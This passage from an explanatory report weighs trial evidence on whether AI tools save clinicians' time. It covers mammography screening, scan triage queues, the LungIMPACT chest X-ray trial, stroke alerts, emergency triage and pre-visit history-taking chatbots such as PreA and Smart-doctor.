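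The correction matters a great deal. In the raw data, the detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0, and the recall rate was higher with AI, at 44.5 against 38.4. The researchers got similar results with several other methods, and a sham intervention that should have shown no effect showed almost none. Still, readers have to trust the statistical model, which they don't have to do with MASAI.

The types of extra cancer also differed between the two studies. In PRAIM, there was one additional cancer per 1,000 women, and in situ cancers in the milk ducts made up 0.6 of that increase. The increase in invasive cancers was not statistically significant. In MASAI, most of the extra cancers were invasive. Eisemann and colleagues had no interval cancer results yet, so we can't tell from PRAIM how many women benefited from the additional detections.

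### Reading times and the unread 57%

PRAIM measured reading time, which MASAI did not. The median reading took 16 seconds for a mammogram tagged normal, 30 seconds for one with no tag and 99 seconds for one that set off the safety net. The mean was 39 seconds for mammograms tagged normal and 67 seconds for the others.

This does not show that the software made radiologists faster, because the researchers could time readings only in the AI group and had no comparison with radiologists who read without tags. Mammograms that a program finds clearly normal are probably quick for a radiologist to read too.

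Eisemann and colleagues then calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the 56.7% of mammograms tagged normal, which would have cut radiologists' readings by the same share. Compared with the control group, the cancer detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher and recalls 15% lower. Detection would have stayed higher because the safety net led to 204 cancer diagnoses, while radiologists found 20 cancers among the mammograms tagged normal, about one in 7,700.

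Leaving normal-tagged mammograms unread would save a smaller share of reading time than of readings, because they are quicker to read. Based on the mean times above, it would save 43% of reading time.

The count of 20 may also be too low. In the control group, radiologists submitted their readings without the AI viewer and found 25 cancers among 107,164 mammograms that the software classified as normal, or about one in 4,300. That is nearly twice the rate in the AI group. The numbers are small and patients were not randomly assigned to the groups, so this could be chance or a difference between patients. But radiologists could also have looked less carefully at a mammogram once they had seen the word "normal". If so, the software misses more cancers than the AI group's figures suggest, and some of them already go unnoticed even when two radiologists read each mammogram.

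This was a calculation, and every woman in PRAIM had at least one human reader. Programmes that issue results without a doctor raise further questions about safety and liability.

### Why the saving needs two readers to begin with

AI cut the workload in Sweden because radiologists there were reading every mammogram twice. The American cardiologist Eric Topol points out that American screening relies on a single radiologist, and he questions whether the large cut in workload would carry over. It probably would not, judging by the table, which shows readings per 1,000 women and leaves out consensus meetings.

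| | Now | One reader for scores 1–9, two for the rest | Normal-tagged mammograms left unread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country with double reading | 2,000 | 1,079 | 866 |
| Country with single reading | 1,000 | 1,079 | 433 |

If an American clinic adopted the Swedish workflow, its radiologists would do about 8% more readings than now. They might find more cancers, which could justify the extra work. Where only one person reads each mammogram, the software can save work only by replacing that person for some women. Topol expects a large saving from handing the very low-risk mammograms to the software, which is similar to the PRAIM calculation.

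Many poorer countries have no national mammography programme and few radiologists to staff one, so the software has no existing readings to replace. A government starting a programme could plan for one radiologist plus software per mammogram, and so need roughly half as many readers as a European programme. That makes the new service cheaper to set up, but it does not free up anyone who is working today. AJMC lists the difficulty of adopting the system with fewer resources among the trial's limitations.

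Even in a country with double reading, the saving depends on whether AI replaces a reader. In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study in which AI and two radiologists assessed the same mammograms, one radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists and recalled 4% fewer women. Replacing the second reader entirely sets h to zero and saves half of all readings. The study also tested AI as a third reader alongside two radiologists, an approach that *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* also covers. A third reader may catch more cancers, but it saves no readings and adds a consensus discussion for every case that only the software flags.

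### What national programmes are doing

Denmark's Capital Region already uses AI in its screening programme, as do some clinics in Hungary and the United States, according to *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, the report of a British study called GEMINI. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, a review, reports that with AI, the Danish detection rate rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screens, false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63%, and the reading workload fell by 33.5%. If radiologists read each mammogram either once or twice, a cut of that size means they still read about a third of them twice. The Danish study was not randomised, so AI may not account for all of the improvement.

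The GEMINI study compared several ways of using AI in British breast screening. *Pioneering study finds AI increases cancer detection by more than 10 percent* (2026), a university announcement in Times Higher Education, reports that AI increased cancer detection by 10.4% and could cut workload by more than 30%. The team included Kheiron Medical Technologies, which develops such software.

In QuaMaDi, a German programme for breast diagnosis, two radiologists used to assess every mammogram. Since July 2025, AI has been able to give the second reading, according to the health insurer AOK (2025). Germany is also preparing to screen more women. The radiation-protection basis for screening women aged 45 to 49 has been in place since March 2026, according to *Konkretisierung des Auftrags des Gemeinsamen Bundesausschusses* (2026) from the G-BA, the committee that decides what public health insurance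 covers. The committee had already raised the upper age limit. Any readings that AI saves German radiologists may be offset by the mammograms of these additional women.

Ireland's health service is exploring AI for its breast screening programme because of rising demand and a shortage of radiographers, according to The Irish Times' *AI being examined for use in State’s breast cancer screening* (2026). Radiographers take the mammograms and radiologists usually read them, so software that replaces a reader would do little to ease that shortage. Norway is running a trial similar to the Swedish one.

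The largest test, EDITH, began in the United Kingdom in November 2026. It plans to randomise about 660,000 women at some 30 centres, according to its ISRCTN registration, *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), though more recent announcements put the number at nearly 700,000. The trial randomises by clinic day, so all women who come to a centre on the same day get the same kind of reading. One group gets standard double reading. In the second, AI replaces the second reader. In the third, AI scores each mammogram first, then one person reads those with low scores and two people read those with high scores, much as in Sweden. Each centre uses one AI product, allocated at random.

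The researchers count one additional cancer detected per 1,000 women as a meaningful gain and will accept up to two additional recalls per 1,000. If each recall takes an hour of a radiologist's time, two more per 1,000 women would use up about an eighth of the time saved by dropping one reading per woman. Workload is a secondary outcome, which the researchers plan to measure by counting readings, arbitrations and recalls and recording readers' time on task.

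张 (2026) reports in *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验*, from the Chinese news agency Xinhua, that about 2.1 million women are screened in the UK each year and that the health service will change its practice only if AI-supported reading proves as safe and effective as the present system. At Norwegian reading times and working hours, one fewer reading per woman would save about 28 full-time positions, before any change in arbitration or recalls. This fits the Royal College of Radiologists' response in *'Real potential but not a quick fix'*, which welcomes the UK trial but warns that it won't meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

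The trial won't settle the safety question soon either. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that recruitment will take three years, and the last women are due to join in late 2028, according to the registration. British women come for screening every three years, so the full count of interval cancers can't be ready before the end of 2031.

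## Putting urgent cases first in the queue

Software can take over a reading in breast screening, but triage software only moves the scans it rates as urgent to the front of the reading list. Patients with flagged scans wait less and the others wait longer. The department still reads the same number of scans a day.

### Ten X-rays and one reader

Suppose ten chest X-rays are waiting for one radiologist, who takes five minutes to read each. If she reads them in order of arrival, she finishes the first after five minutes and the last after fifty. Now suppose software flags the fourth, seventh and tenth, and she reads those three first.

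| Average time until the X-ray is read | In order of arrival | Flagged X-rays first |
|---|---|---|
| The 3 flagged X-rays | 35 minutes | 10 minutes |
| The 7 others | 24 minutes | 35 minutes |
| All 10 | 27.5 minutes | 27.5 minutes |

The three flagged patients gain 75 minutes between them, and the other seven lose 75. The radiologist finishes after 50 minutes either way.

The overall average wait stays the same because every X-ray takes equally long to read. If reading times differ, starting with the quick ones lowers the average, according to *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms* (Thompson, Levine and colleagues, 2023), a study from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). But suspicious scans are often slow to read. In the German screening study, the median reading time was six times as long for mammograms that set off the software's safety net as for those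 tagged normal.

Software errors make some patients worse off. If the second X-ray shows a collapsed lung that the software misses, the radiologist reaches it after 25 minutes instead of 10. A false alarm at the front of the queue delays everyone behind it.

The benefit also depends on how busy the radiologist is, which Thompson and colleagues calculate with queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines. In their simplest model, scans arrive at random, and a single radiologist interrupts an ordinary scan whenever a flagged one comes in. Without the software, a scan waits on average

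wait = T × ρ / (1 − ρ)

where T is the average reading time and ρ (rho) is the share of the radiologist's time that incoming scans fill. With the software, flagged scans wait only for each other, so the same formula gives their wait if ρ counts flagged scans alone. The table shows the results for a reading time of five minutes, with the software flagging 30% of scans.

| Average wait | Radiologist busy 90% of the time | Radiologist busy 50% of the time |
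|---|---|---|
| All scans, without software | 45 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Flagged scans | 2 minutes | 1 minute |
| Other scans | 63 minutes | 7 minutes |

Flagged patients gain 43 minutes in the busy department and four in the quiet one.

*Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time* (Thompson, Fergus and colleagues, 2025) compared a more detailed version of this model with records from an American academic hospital that had introduced software to flag CT scans with a suspected pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. During weekday working hours, when a new scan arrived about every two minutes, the average time to a first report for patients with a clot fell from 69 minutes to 47. On nights and weekends, when a scan arrived about every three minutes, it fell from 45 minutes to 42, which could be chance. The model had predicted reductions of 30 and 2 minutes, respectively.

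This was a before-and-after study, and the researchers had to discard about a third of the scans because the recorded times put the report before the scan. Judging by the software's published accuracy, it flagged less than 1% of everything these radiologists read, so other patients probably waited only slightly longer. That delay may grow as hospitals add more tools. *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (2025) models several tools on one reading list and finds that, in some settings, waits fall for patients whose condition a tool can detect. Patients with an urgent condition that no tool covers would be in the same position as the seven unflagged X-rays.

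### The LungIMPACT trial

A shorter wait for the report is useful if it leads to earlier treatment. LungIMPACT, a large randomised trial, tested this for lung cancer, where a chest X-ray is often the first test and a suspicious one should lead to a CT scan. Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026) published the results in *Nature Medicine* as *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*.

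Between July 2023 and December 2024, five NHS trusts (the bodies that run public hospitals in England) used qXR, a program from the Indian company Qure.ai, on the chest X-rays of adults referred by their GPs. The researchers randomised weekdays rather than patients. On half the days, the software sent an alert to the reading list for each X-ray it judged abnormal, so that staff could report it immediately. The radiologists and specially trained radiographers who reported the X-rays could see the software's marks on all trial days, so the trial tested only the effect of reordering the list.

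The analysis covered 93,326 X-rays from 86,945 patients, 558 of whom turned out to have lung cancer.

| Median time from chest X-ray to | Days without reordering | Days with reordering |
|---|---|---|
| Report | 47 hours | 34 hours |
| CT scan, for any reason | 53 days | 53 days |
| CT scan, counting only those within 14 days | 8 days | 8 days |
| Urgent referral for suspected lung cancer | 15 days | 14 days |
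| Lung cancer diagnosis | 46 days | 44 days |
| Start of cancer treatment | 72.5 days | 76 days |

Only the time to the report differed significantly. Patients' cancers were also at similar stages at diagnosis in the two groups.

The 53-day wait for a CT scan is longer than the wait for a diagnosis because the researchers counted every later CT scan, including those for unrelated problems. They did this so as not to miss patients whom a normal AI result had wrongly reassured. When they checked the records by hand, they found that no CT scan done more than 14 days after the X-ray had resulted from it. Among scans done within 14 days, the median wait was 8 days in both groups. Slightly more patients had a CT scan in that period on days with reordering (3.4% against 3.0%), but Woznitza and colleagues did not test this difference.

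The trial was large enough to detect a useful gain. Its ISRCTN registration, *Does triage of chest X-rays with artificial intelligence shorten the time to…* (2023), set a target of eight trusts and 150,000 X-rays. But the researchers calculated that 265 cancers per group would be enough to detect a ten-day improvement, and they had 269 and 289. The confidence interval for time to diagnosis runs from 17% shorter to 16% longer, so a gain of about a week remains possible.

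### What happens after the report

The software can analyse an X-ray within 30 seconds, according to *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software*, a study of the same program in Scotland. The median report still took 34 hours, long after the patient had gone home. Even if the whole 13-hour saving had carried through, it would have cut the 46 days to diagnosis by only about 1%, which patients would hardly have noticed.

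Nick Woznitza, who led the trial, says in the University College London Hospitals announcement *AI-driven prioritisation of abnormal chest X-rays does not speed up lung cancer…* that "The bottleneck isn't the reporting; it's everything that happens next." Someone has to tell the patient, book a CT scan, find a clinic appointment and discuss the case at a meeting of specialists. The NHS standard is a CT scan within 72 hours of a suspicious X-ray, preferably on the same day. In the whole trial, only 477 patients had a CT scan within 72 hours, 241 on days with reordering and 236 on days without. Only 172 had a scan on the same day. Woznitza and colleagues suggest that England's shortage of CT scanners, radiologists and radiographers may explain why so few patients were scanned quickly.

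An earlier trial without AI at a London hospital shows that faster reporting can speed up diagnosis when a follow-up scan is available the same day. In *Impact of radiographer immediate reporting of X-rays of the chest*, Woznitza, Ghimire and colleagues (2022) randomised half-day sessions to immediate or routine reporting. In the immediate sessions, a radiographer reported the X-ray before the patient left and offered a same-day CT scan if it looked suspicious. In the routine sessions, a radiographer reported it within 24 hours. The median time to diagnosis was 32 days with immediate reporting and 63 days with routine reporting.

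Reports came only about an hour sooner, with a median of under an hour in one group and one hour in the other, which can't account for a month's difference. Patients probably benefited because they were still in the building when staff could offer them a scan. The trial had only 49 cancers, so the true gain could be quite different from 31 days, though a neighbouring hospital without immediate reporting also had a median of 63 days.

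The LungIMPACT researchers advise hospitals not to reorder GP chest X-rays in this way, because it adds cost and complexity without speeding up diagnosis. They suggest that an AI alert could instead prompt an immediate human review, followed by a prearranged set of tests if the reviewer agrees. That would require free CT appointments. Without them, a flagged patient scanned the same day would take someone else's slot, and the queue would move from the X-ray department to the CT scanner.

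### The discrepancies and the 53 cancers

In the trial, the software and the reporter disagreed on 28,261 X-rays, or 30%. This is partly because the researchers compared them on 29 kinds of finding, so a disagreement about an enlarged heart counted as much as one about a possible tumour.

Experienced radiologists and radiographers reviewed 26,505 of these X-rays, which UCLH rounds up to 28,000 reviews. They skipped the other 1,756 because the disagreements were over less serious findings and they had already reviewed enough of that kind. At an assumed two minutes each, the reviews would have taken nearly 900 hours.

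In 21,511 cases, the reviewers found nothing that needed action. The paper gives 6,750 X-rays with actionable findings, but that figure seems to include the 1,756 that nobody reviewed, because the reviewers' recommendations add up to 4,994. Most of these recommendations (3,077) were for the GP to follow up incidental findings. Another 672 were for suspected lung cancers, 232 of which were later confirmed.

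The reviews were a safety measure for the trial, and a hospital using the software wouldn't have to repeat them. Reporters also told the researchers that they could dismiss most false alarms quickly, but there were many of them. Among the X-rays with a discrepancy, the reviewers accepted 1,306 of the software's marks for nodules (small round spots that can be early cancers) and rejected 5,783.

Some disagreements between the reporter and the software may have mattered a great deal. The researchers grouped the 558 patients with lung cancer by whether the reporter, the software or both had called the X-ray abnormal.

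| X-ray called abnormal by | Patients with lung cancer | Median time to diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Reporter and software | 450 | 38 days |
| Reporter only | 22 | 50 days |
| Software only | 53 | 106 days |
| Neither | 33 | 177 days |

The 53 patients whose X-rays were flagged only by the software waited almost three times as long as those whose X-rays were flagged by both the software and a human reader. Some of the 53 might have had their cancer found at an earlier stage.

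Woznitza and colleagues know of only a few cases in which the reporter definitely made a mistake, so the 53 cancers should not all be counted as ones that the software found and doctors missed. The reporters could see the software's marks, so they had either overlooked or rejected them. An X-ray also counted as abnormal if the software marked anything at all, even if the mark had nothing to do with the cancer.

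Following up every such flag would also take many CT scans. Among the 21,511 X-rays in which the reviewers saw nothing to act on, 57 were of patients later diagnosed with lung cancer. Scanning everyone in this group would have meant about 380 CT scans for each cancer, in hospitals that already had too few CT appointments. The researchers propose combining the software's findings with the patient's underlying risk, which might narrow the group enough to make scanning worthwhile.

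### Stroke alerts

Moving a scan up the queue helps a patient if the wait for a reading would otherwise take up much of the time to treatment, and if staff can act on the result immediately. A stroke caused by a clot in a large brain artery comes closer to meeting these conditions than suspected lung cancer does. Specialists can remove the clot through a tube (thrombectomy), but only some hospitals perform the procedure, so others have to recognise the clot and transfer the patient. Stroke software checks the CT scan for a clot and sends the result to the stroke team's phones or computers within minutes.

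*Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times* (Martinez-Gutierrez, Kim and colleagues, 2023) describes a randomised trial in four hospitals that perform thrombectomies, which switched on the software at different times. *Artificial Intelligence in Neurology*, a review, reports that the trial's 243 patients had their thrombectomy 11 minutes sooner with the software's alerts. *Automated Emergent Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Using Viz.ai Software*, which pools 12 studies of one such product, also finds shorter times to treatment.

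*Artificial intelligence imaging decision support for acute stroke treatment in England*, by Nagaratnam, Neuhaus and colleagues, is the largest recent study. It followed 452,952 stroke patients from 2019 to 2023. The share of patients who had a thrombectomy rose from 2.3% to 4.6% in the 26 hospitals that introduced the program Brainomix 360 Stroke, and from 1.6% to 2.6% in the other hospitals. If the share had grown by the same proportion in both groups, it would have reached about 3.7% in the 26 hospitals, so less than half of their increase could be due to the software.

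NHS England's *'Life-changing' AI support helping stroke patients get a second chance* (2025) reports that, in hospitals that send patients elsewhere for thrombectomy, patients left 64 minutes sooner when staff used the AI software. But staff didn't use it for every patient, and may have used it for the clearest cases. NHS England had given all stroke centres such software by summer 2024, so researchers can't run a new comparison with hospitals in England that lack it.

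Results from Sweden show how much the benefit depends on the next step in care. *Implementation of an AI-supported decision-making tool in a high-volume stroke system* (Karlsson, Cadeborn and colleagues, 2026) covers 970 thrombectomy patients in the region around Gothenburg. The median time from the first CT scan to the start of the procedure fell from 47 minutes to 35 after the same software was introduced. Most of the gain came at hospitals that refer patients elsewhere. Ambulance crews in the region wait at the scanner for 20 minutes in case the patient needs a transfer, so a quick decision lets the patient leave in the same ambulance.

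In Catalonia, the alerts themselves made little difference. *CATalyze-AI* (Olive-Gadea, Rizzo and colleagues, 2026) compared 129 patients from before another program was introduced with 136 from afterwards. The two local hospitals took about an hour to request a transfer in both periods. Patients still reached treatment 31 minutes sooner in the second period, apparently because the local hospitals were doing detailed scans of the blood vessels on more patients (81%, up from 28%), so the receiving hospital had to repeat them less often.

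None of these three studies of treatment times showed that patients recovered better. *A Decade of Artificial Intelligence in Stroke Care (2015–2025)* reports that in the randomised trial the odds of living independently after 90 days were 1.3 times as high with the alerts, but the confidence interval runs from 0.42 to 4.0. In Sweden and Catalonia, outcomes were similar before and after the software was introduced. The studies were far too small to show whether the software improves recovery. NHS England estimates that each 20-minute delay reduces the chance of full recovery by about 1%. If that means one patient in 100, saving 11 minutes would help about one in 180, and a trial would need tens of thousands of patients to detect the difference. NHS England also reports that a much larger study by Nagaratnam and colleagues found better outcomes at discharge among patients whose scans went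 through the software. However, those patients may have differed from the rest in other ways.

An alert doesn't always save time, even when the case is urgent. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Neurology* describes a study in which software that flags bleeding in the brain did not shorten the time to the radiologist's report. Radiologists may already have been reading those scans quickly.

Stroke alerts have a mixed effect on doctor shortages. NHS England reports the largest improvements in hospitals without an on-site brain imaging specialist, where the software makes up for some of the missing expertise. But in Sweden, the software's result was used in addition to the radiologist's report, so nobody had fewer scans to read. More thrombectomies also mean more work for the few teams that can perform them.

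### Sorting patients in the emergency department

When patients arrive at an emergency department, a nurse usually decides how urgently each one needs care. Researchers at Yale and Johns Hopkins tested TriageGO, a program that recommends an urgency level to the nurse. JikGuard's *What if AI ran ER triage?* explains that TriageGO uses a random forest, a method that combines the results of many decision trees, rather than an LLM. The nurse still does the assessment, unlike with chatbots that question patients before a visit.

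The study covered about 175,000 visits in three emergency departments. According to the medical website iatroX, nurses using the tool identified 83.1% of the patients who needed critical care, up from 78.8%. The median time from arrival to the first treatment area fell from 12 minutes to 8.

Reordering the queue can't by itself explain a shorter wait for patients as a whole, as the example of the ten X-rays shows. Either some patients waited much longer, which a median can hide, or something besides the order changed. The tool may, for example, have helped nurses send more low-risk patients to a separate area for minor cases. Four minutes is also a small part of most emergency visits, and patients who reach a treatment area sooner still have to wait for a doctor. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (2026), which evaluates the tool's economic effects, has authors from Danaher, the tool's maker.

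A Turkish trial, *Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management* (Boğa, 2026), reports a far larger benefit. It randomised 18,000 adults to an AI-supported system or one of two standard triage scales. The odds of dying in the emergency department were 61% lower with AI than with the Manchester Triage System, one of the two scales. The confidence interval is so narrow that, by a rough calculation, about 6% of the Manchester group must have died there, an extremely high share for adults arriving at an emergency department. Because the trial has a single author and such unusual figures, its result needs confirmation elsewhere before a hospital relies on it.

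## Taking the patient's history before the visit

Unlike reordering a queue, using a chatbot to take the patient's history before the visit could reduce the time a doctor spends with each patient. Doctors spend part of almost every visit asking what is wrong, when it started and what other illnesses the patient has had, and their diagnosis often depends on the answers. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients. In 66 of them, the diagnosis doctors made after reading the referral letter and taking the history matched their final diagnosis.

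### From the patient's phone to the doctor

PreA (short for "preassessment") is a Chinese chatbot built on an OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini. Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, describe how it works:

1. The patient, or a relative, opens the chatbot on a phone and describes the problem by voice or text.
2. The chatbot asks follow-up questions in simple language, usually over eight to ten exchanges.
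3. It proposes one to three possible diagnoses, with the evidence for and against each, and suggests tests.
4. It writes a report for the specialist with the symptoms, past illnesses, family history, suggested tests and treatments, possible diagnoses and a short summary.
5. The specialist reads the report just before seeing the patient.

The chatbot leads the conversation because patients often don't know which details matter. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues tested chatbots with 1,298 people who worked through written medical scenarios. The models alone identified the right condition in 94.9% of scenarios, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%.

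PreA's developers also tried training the model on recordings of 515 real consultations in Chinese clinics. In a simulation with virtual patients, the retrained version copied the clinics' habits, giving no diagnosis in 30% of cases and suggesting no tests in 39%, even where the patient needed them. The developers therefore used the version without this training.

### The PreA trial

Tao and colleagues tested PreA between February and April 2025 in two large hospitals in western China, in a health system where many patients see a specialist without a referral. They randomly assigned patients in the waiting rooms to use the chatbot alone, to use it with an assistant's help, or not to use it. They analysed 2,069 patients, who saw 111 specialists in 24 fields. For patients who did not use the chatbot, the specialist received a report containing only age and sex.

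| Average minutes per patient | Chatbot alone | Chatbot with assistant | No chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's time with the chatbot | 3.51 | 3.48 | none |
| Doctor reading the report | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| Consultation | 3.14 | 3.17 | 4.41 |
| Doctor's total time | 3.39 | 3.42 | 4.48 |

Patients who used the chatbot alone had consultations that were 1.27 minutes, or 28.7%, shorter (confidence interval 22.7% to 34.8%). This excludes the time the doctor spent reading the chatbot's report before the consultation. Including it reduces the saving to 1.09 minutes, or 24%. Help from an assistant made no difference, which suggests that a hospital could run the chatbot without extra staff for patients who can manage a phone conversation, as everyone in the trial had to.

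Similar doctors outside the trial saw about 25 patients per shift. If all 25 used the chatbot, the doctor would save about 27 minutes per shift, or 54 minutes on a day with two shifts. If a shift lasts four hours, 25 visits of 4.4 minutes take up about 45% of it. Shortening the visits by 28.7% and spending 2% of the shift reading reports would free about 11% of the doctor's time. That is more than double the 4.5% calculated for replacing a reader in Norwegian breast screening.

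Doctors in the trial saw 28.5 patients per shift, compared with 24.8 for matched doctors outside it. Patients of both groups waited about 34 minutes. The researchers did not choose the participating doctors at random, so those doctors may already have worked faster. Whether saved time leads to extra appointments also depends on how a clinic books its patients.

### Would it save as much in a 15-minute visit?

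The answer depends on whether the chatbot saves a fixed number of minutes or a fixed share of the visit. The table shows both cases for a doctor with 20 visits a day, after subtracting the extra reading time measured in the trial.

| | Saving per 15-minute visit | Saving per day |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot saves 1.27 minutes, as in the trial | 1.1 minutes (7%) | 22 minutes |
| Chatbot saves 28.7% of the visit | 4.1 minutes (27%) | 83 minutes |

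The true figure is probably closer to the lower one. A chatbot can replace some of the doctor's questions, but the doctor still has to examine the patient, explain the diagnosis and agree on a treatment. If the questioning takes five minutes, the chatbot would have to replace nearly all of it to save four. In many countries, specialists start with a referral letter from a family doctor that already contains some of the history, whereas the Chinese specialists started with the patient's age and sex. However, patients with several illnesses have longer histories, so the chatbot might save more time for them than it did in the trial.

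There is little direct evidence from longer visits. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), a Google study, tested a chatbot that helps patients prepare for an appointment by gathering their symptoms, writing a summary and listing questions for the doctor. The 802 American adults used either this chatbot or a basic one built on the same model. In a survey of some of them, preparedness was 73.8% with the preparation chatbot and 62.0% with the basic one. The researchers left effects on the visit itself to future studies. Patients who arrive with a list of questions may describe their problem more quickly, but they may also ask more questions.

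### What the shorter visits might cost

In *Co-designed, patient-facing large language models for primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a commentary on the trial, Basu (2026) accepts the time saving as the most reliable result because it comes from platform and hospital records. He is more cautious about the ratings. Doctors scored the chatbot's reports at 3.69 out of 5 for usefulness in coordinating care, compared with 1.73 for the control reports, which gave only age and sex. Almost any written history would score better than that. Patients also found it easier to communicate with the doctor after using the chatbot (3.99 against 3.44), but they knew which group they were in.

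Even the time measurement has a weakness. Doctors could tell from the report whether a patient had used the chatbot, and they may have hurried those visits because they expected them to be shorter.

Basu also points out that the chatbot shifts some work to patients, who spent three and a half minutes answering questions to save the doctor about one. This is a small burden in a waiting room, since they are waiting anyway. Answering questions is harder for people who read poorly or struggle with phones, and Basu worries that poorer patients could end up dealing mainly with software while richer ones keep their time with a doctor.

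His most serious objection is about safety. Visits were already short at 4.4 minutes, and the trial did not test whether doctors made the right diagnosis in 3.1 minutes. It also did not count repeat visits or harm to patients. The trial saved 1.09 minutes per patient, and a visit takes about 3.4 minutes of a doctor's time, so one extra return visit for every three patients would cancel the saving. That would be a large increase, so the time saving is fairly robust, but a missed diagnosis matters for the patient even if it takes none of the doctor's time.

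### Do AI reports change doctors' decisions?

A doctor who reads a suggested diagnosis before meeting the patient may stop considering other diagnoses. This is a form of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. Tao and colleagues tried to reduce this bias by showing the report only on the patient's phone, so doctors couldn't copy it into their notes.

The researchers then trained a program to distinguish between notes by doctors who had read a chatbot report and notes by doctors who hadn't, and it barely did better than chance. The numbers of diagnoses, tests and treatments in the notes were also similar. Basu calls this weaker evidence than a direct record of when doctors accepted or rejected the chatbot's suggestions. The reports and notes disagreed in only 2.8% to 5.7% of cases, but in roughly another quarter to a third, the doctor's notes didn't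 mention the point.

The trial also can't separate the effects of the history and the suggested diagnosis, because PreA's reports contained both, as the review *Generative AI for Establishing the Chief Complaint* points out. In *AI pre-consultation support in outpatient clinics*, Chitla, Cui and Li (2026) registered a smaller Chinese experiment that tests them separately. Patients answer questions on a tablet before seeing a specialist. In one group, the software drafts a summary of the history for the medical record. In another, it drafts the whole note, including a diagnosis and a treatment plan. Doctors can use, edit or discard the drafts. A control group follows the usual procedure.

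The researchers planned to compare consultation times, check doctors' diagnoses against an expert's, and record how much of each draft the doctors kept. If the full draft led to more wrong diagnoses than the summary alone, that would be evidence of distortion. Data collection was due to end in April 2026, but the registry page had no results in May. With only about 50 visits per group, the study could miss even serious harm. If doctors are right 80% of the time without the software, the study would reliably detect a drop only if accuracy fell to about 55% or lower.

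*Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment, run with a public hospital in Sichuan in June 2025, in which a chatbot advised patients and sent the doctor nothing. When patients booked online with participating doctors, the researchers randomly gave half of them a link to the chatbot. They analysed 11,666 visits.

Only 17% of patients who received a link to the chatbot used it. But among all patients who received the link, the share of visits ending in a prescription fell by 4.6 percentage points from about 87%, and the share with a diagnostic test rose by 2.7 points from about 23%. Among those who used the chatbot, the estimated changes were a 27-point fall in prescriptions and a 16-point rise in tests. One possible reason is that the chatbot recommended tests without any caution 94.5% of the time it mentioned them, but attached warnings to most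 mentions of medicines. The changes were concentrated among doctors who said they were open to what patients had learned elsewhere.

For every 1,000 patients offered the chatbot, about 27 more visits involved a test, which staff had to carry out and interpret. Patients were also 1.2 percentage points less likely to return within two weeks, though this result is only marginally significant. Visits at the hospital average nine minutes, so 12 fewer return visits per 1,000 patients would save doctors less than two hours, or about six seconds per patient.

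Chen and colleagues' survey of patients also suggests a drawback to the chatbot. Of the patients offered it, 84.5% intended to follow the doctor's advice fully, compared with about 90% of the others. But few patients answered the survey, and the hospital's records show no difference in whether patients bought their medicines or completed their tests.

The experiment's visits lasted twice as long as PreA's, so it might have shown whether the time saving grows with visit length. Its registration, *Generative AI in Outpatient Healthcare* (Chen, 2025), lists visit length among the main outcomes. The published results cover prescriptions, tests, spending and return visits, but not visit length.

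Two other registered experiments concern patients who show the doctor an AI diagnosis. *Physician Responses to Patient Use of Generative AI for Self-Diagnosis* (Burtch, 2026) covers online consultations. In *The Impact of AI on Professional Decision-Making*, Miao and Wang (2025) send trained actors to doctors to see whether the doctors adopt or resist the AI's suggestion. Their experiment runs until the end of 2026.

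### Tests before the doctor in Shanghai

In many Chinese hospitals, a patient queues to see a doctor, who orders tests, and then queues again to show the doctor the results. At Shanghai Children's Medical Center, a program called Smart-doctor can replace the first visit. A parent scans a code with a phone and answers questions, and the program orders tests. The child then sees a doctor once, with the results ready.

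*Using artificial intelligence to reduce queuing time and improve satisfaction* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2022) compared this route with the usual one in a randomised trial of 626 children with a cough, diarrhoea, vomiting or pain when urinating. The trial excluded 45 children with more complicated symptoms. Smart-doctor could order only simple, inexpensive tests such as routine blood tests and abdominal ultrasound. In an earlier check against guidelines, its test orders were fully correct for 92% of children with respiratory diseases and 85% of those with stomach and bowel diseases.

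| Median time | Smart-doctor | Usual route |
|---|---|---|
| Whole hospital visit | 40 minutes | 110 minutes |
| Tests | 19 minutes | 18 minutes |
| Doctor's consultation | 21 seconds | 2 minutes 41 seconds |

Families saved 70 minutes, while the doctor saved at most about two and a half. Most of the families' saving came from skipping a queue, which takes none of the doctor's time. In the PreA trial, by contrast, doctors had less work but patients waited just as long. A hospital that advertises shorter waits may therefore have done little to ease its shortage of doctors.

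The time saved for doctors is also uncertain. Twenty-one seconds is very little time for a consultation, which the researchers define as questioning a parent, examining a child and writing a prescription. Average drug charges were nearly 80% lower in the Smart-doctor group, although the children's symptoms were similar. Either doctors treated these children very differently or the records missed part of their care.

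The trial has other problems. The two groups should have been alike, but 85% of the Smart-doctor group came on a weekday, compared with 67% of the others, and twice as many had made an appointment. Gaps this large are unlikely to be chance. The median queue in the usual group is 22 minutes in the abstract and 46 minutes in the results table. The Smart-doctor group's nine-minute queue is supposed to run from registration until the child first sees the doctor, yet these children's tests alone took about 19 minutes. The time saved for families is large enough that some of it is probably real, but the trial is weak evidence on doctors' time.

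### Answering questions at the reception desk

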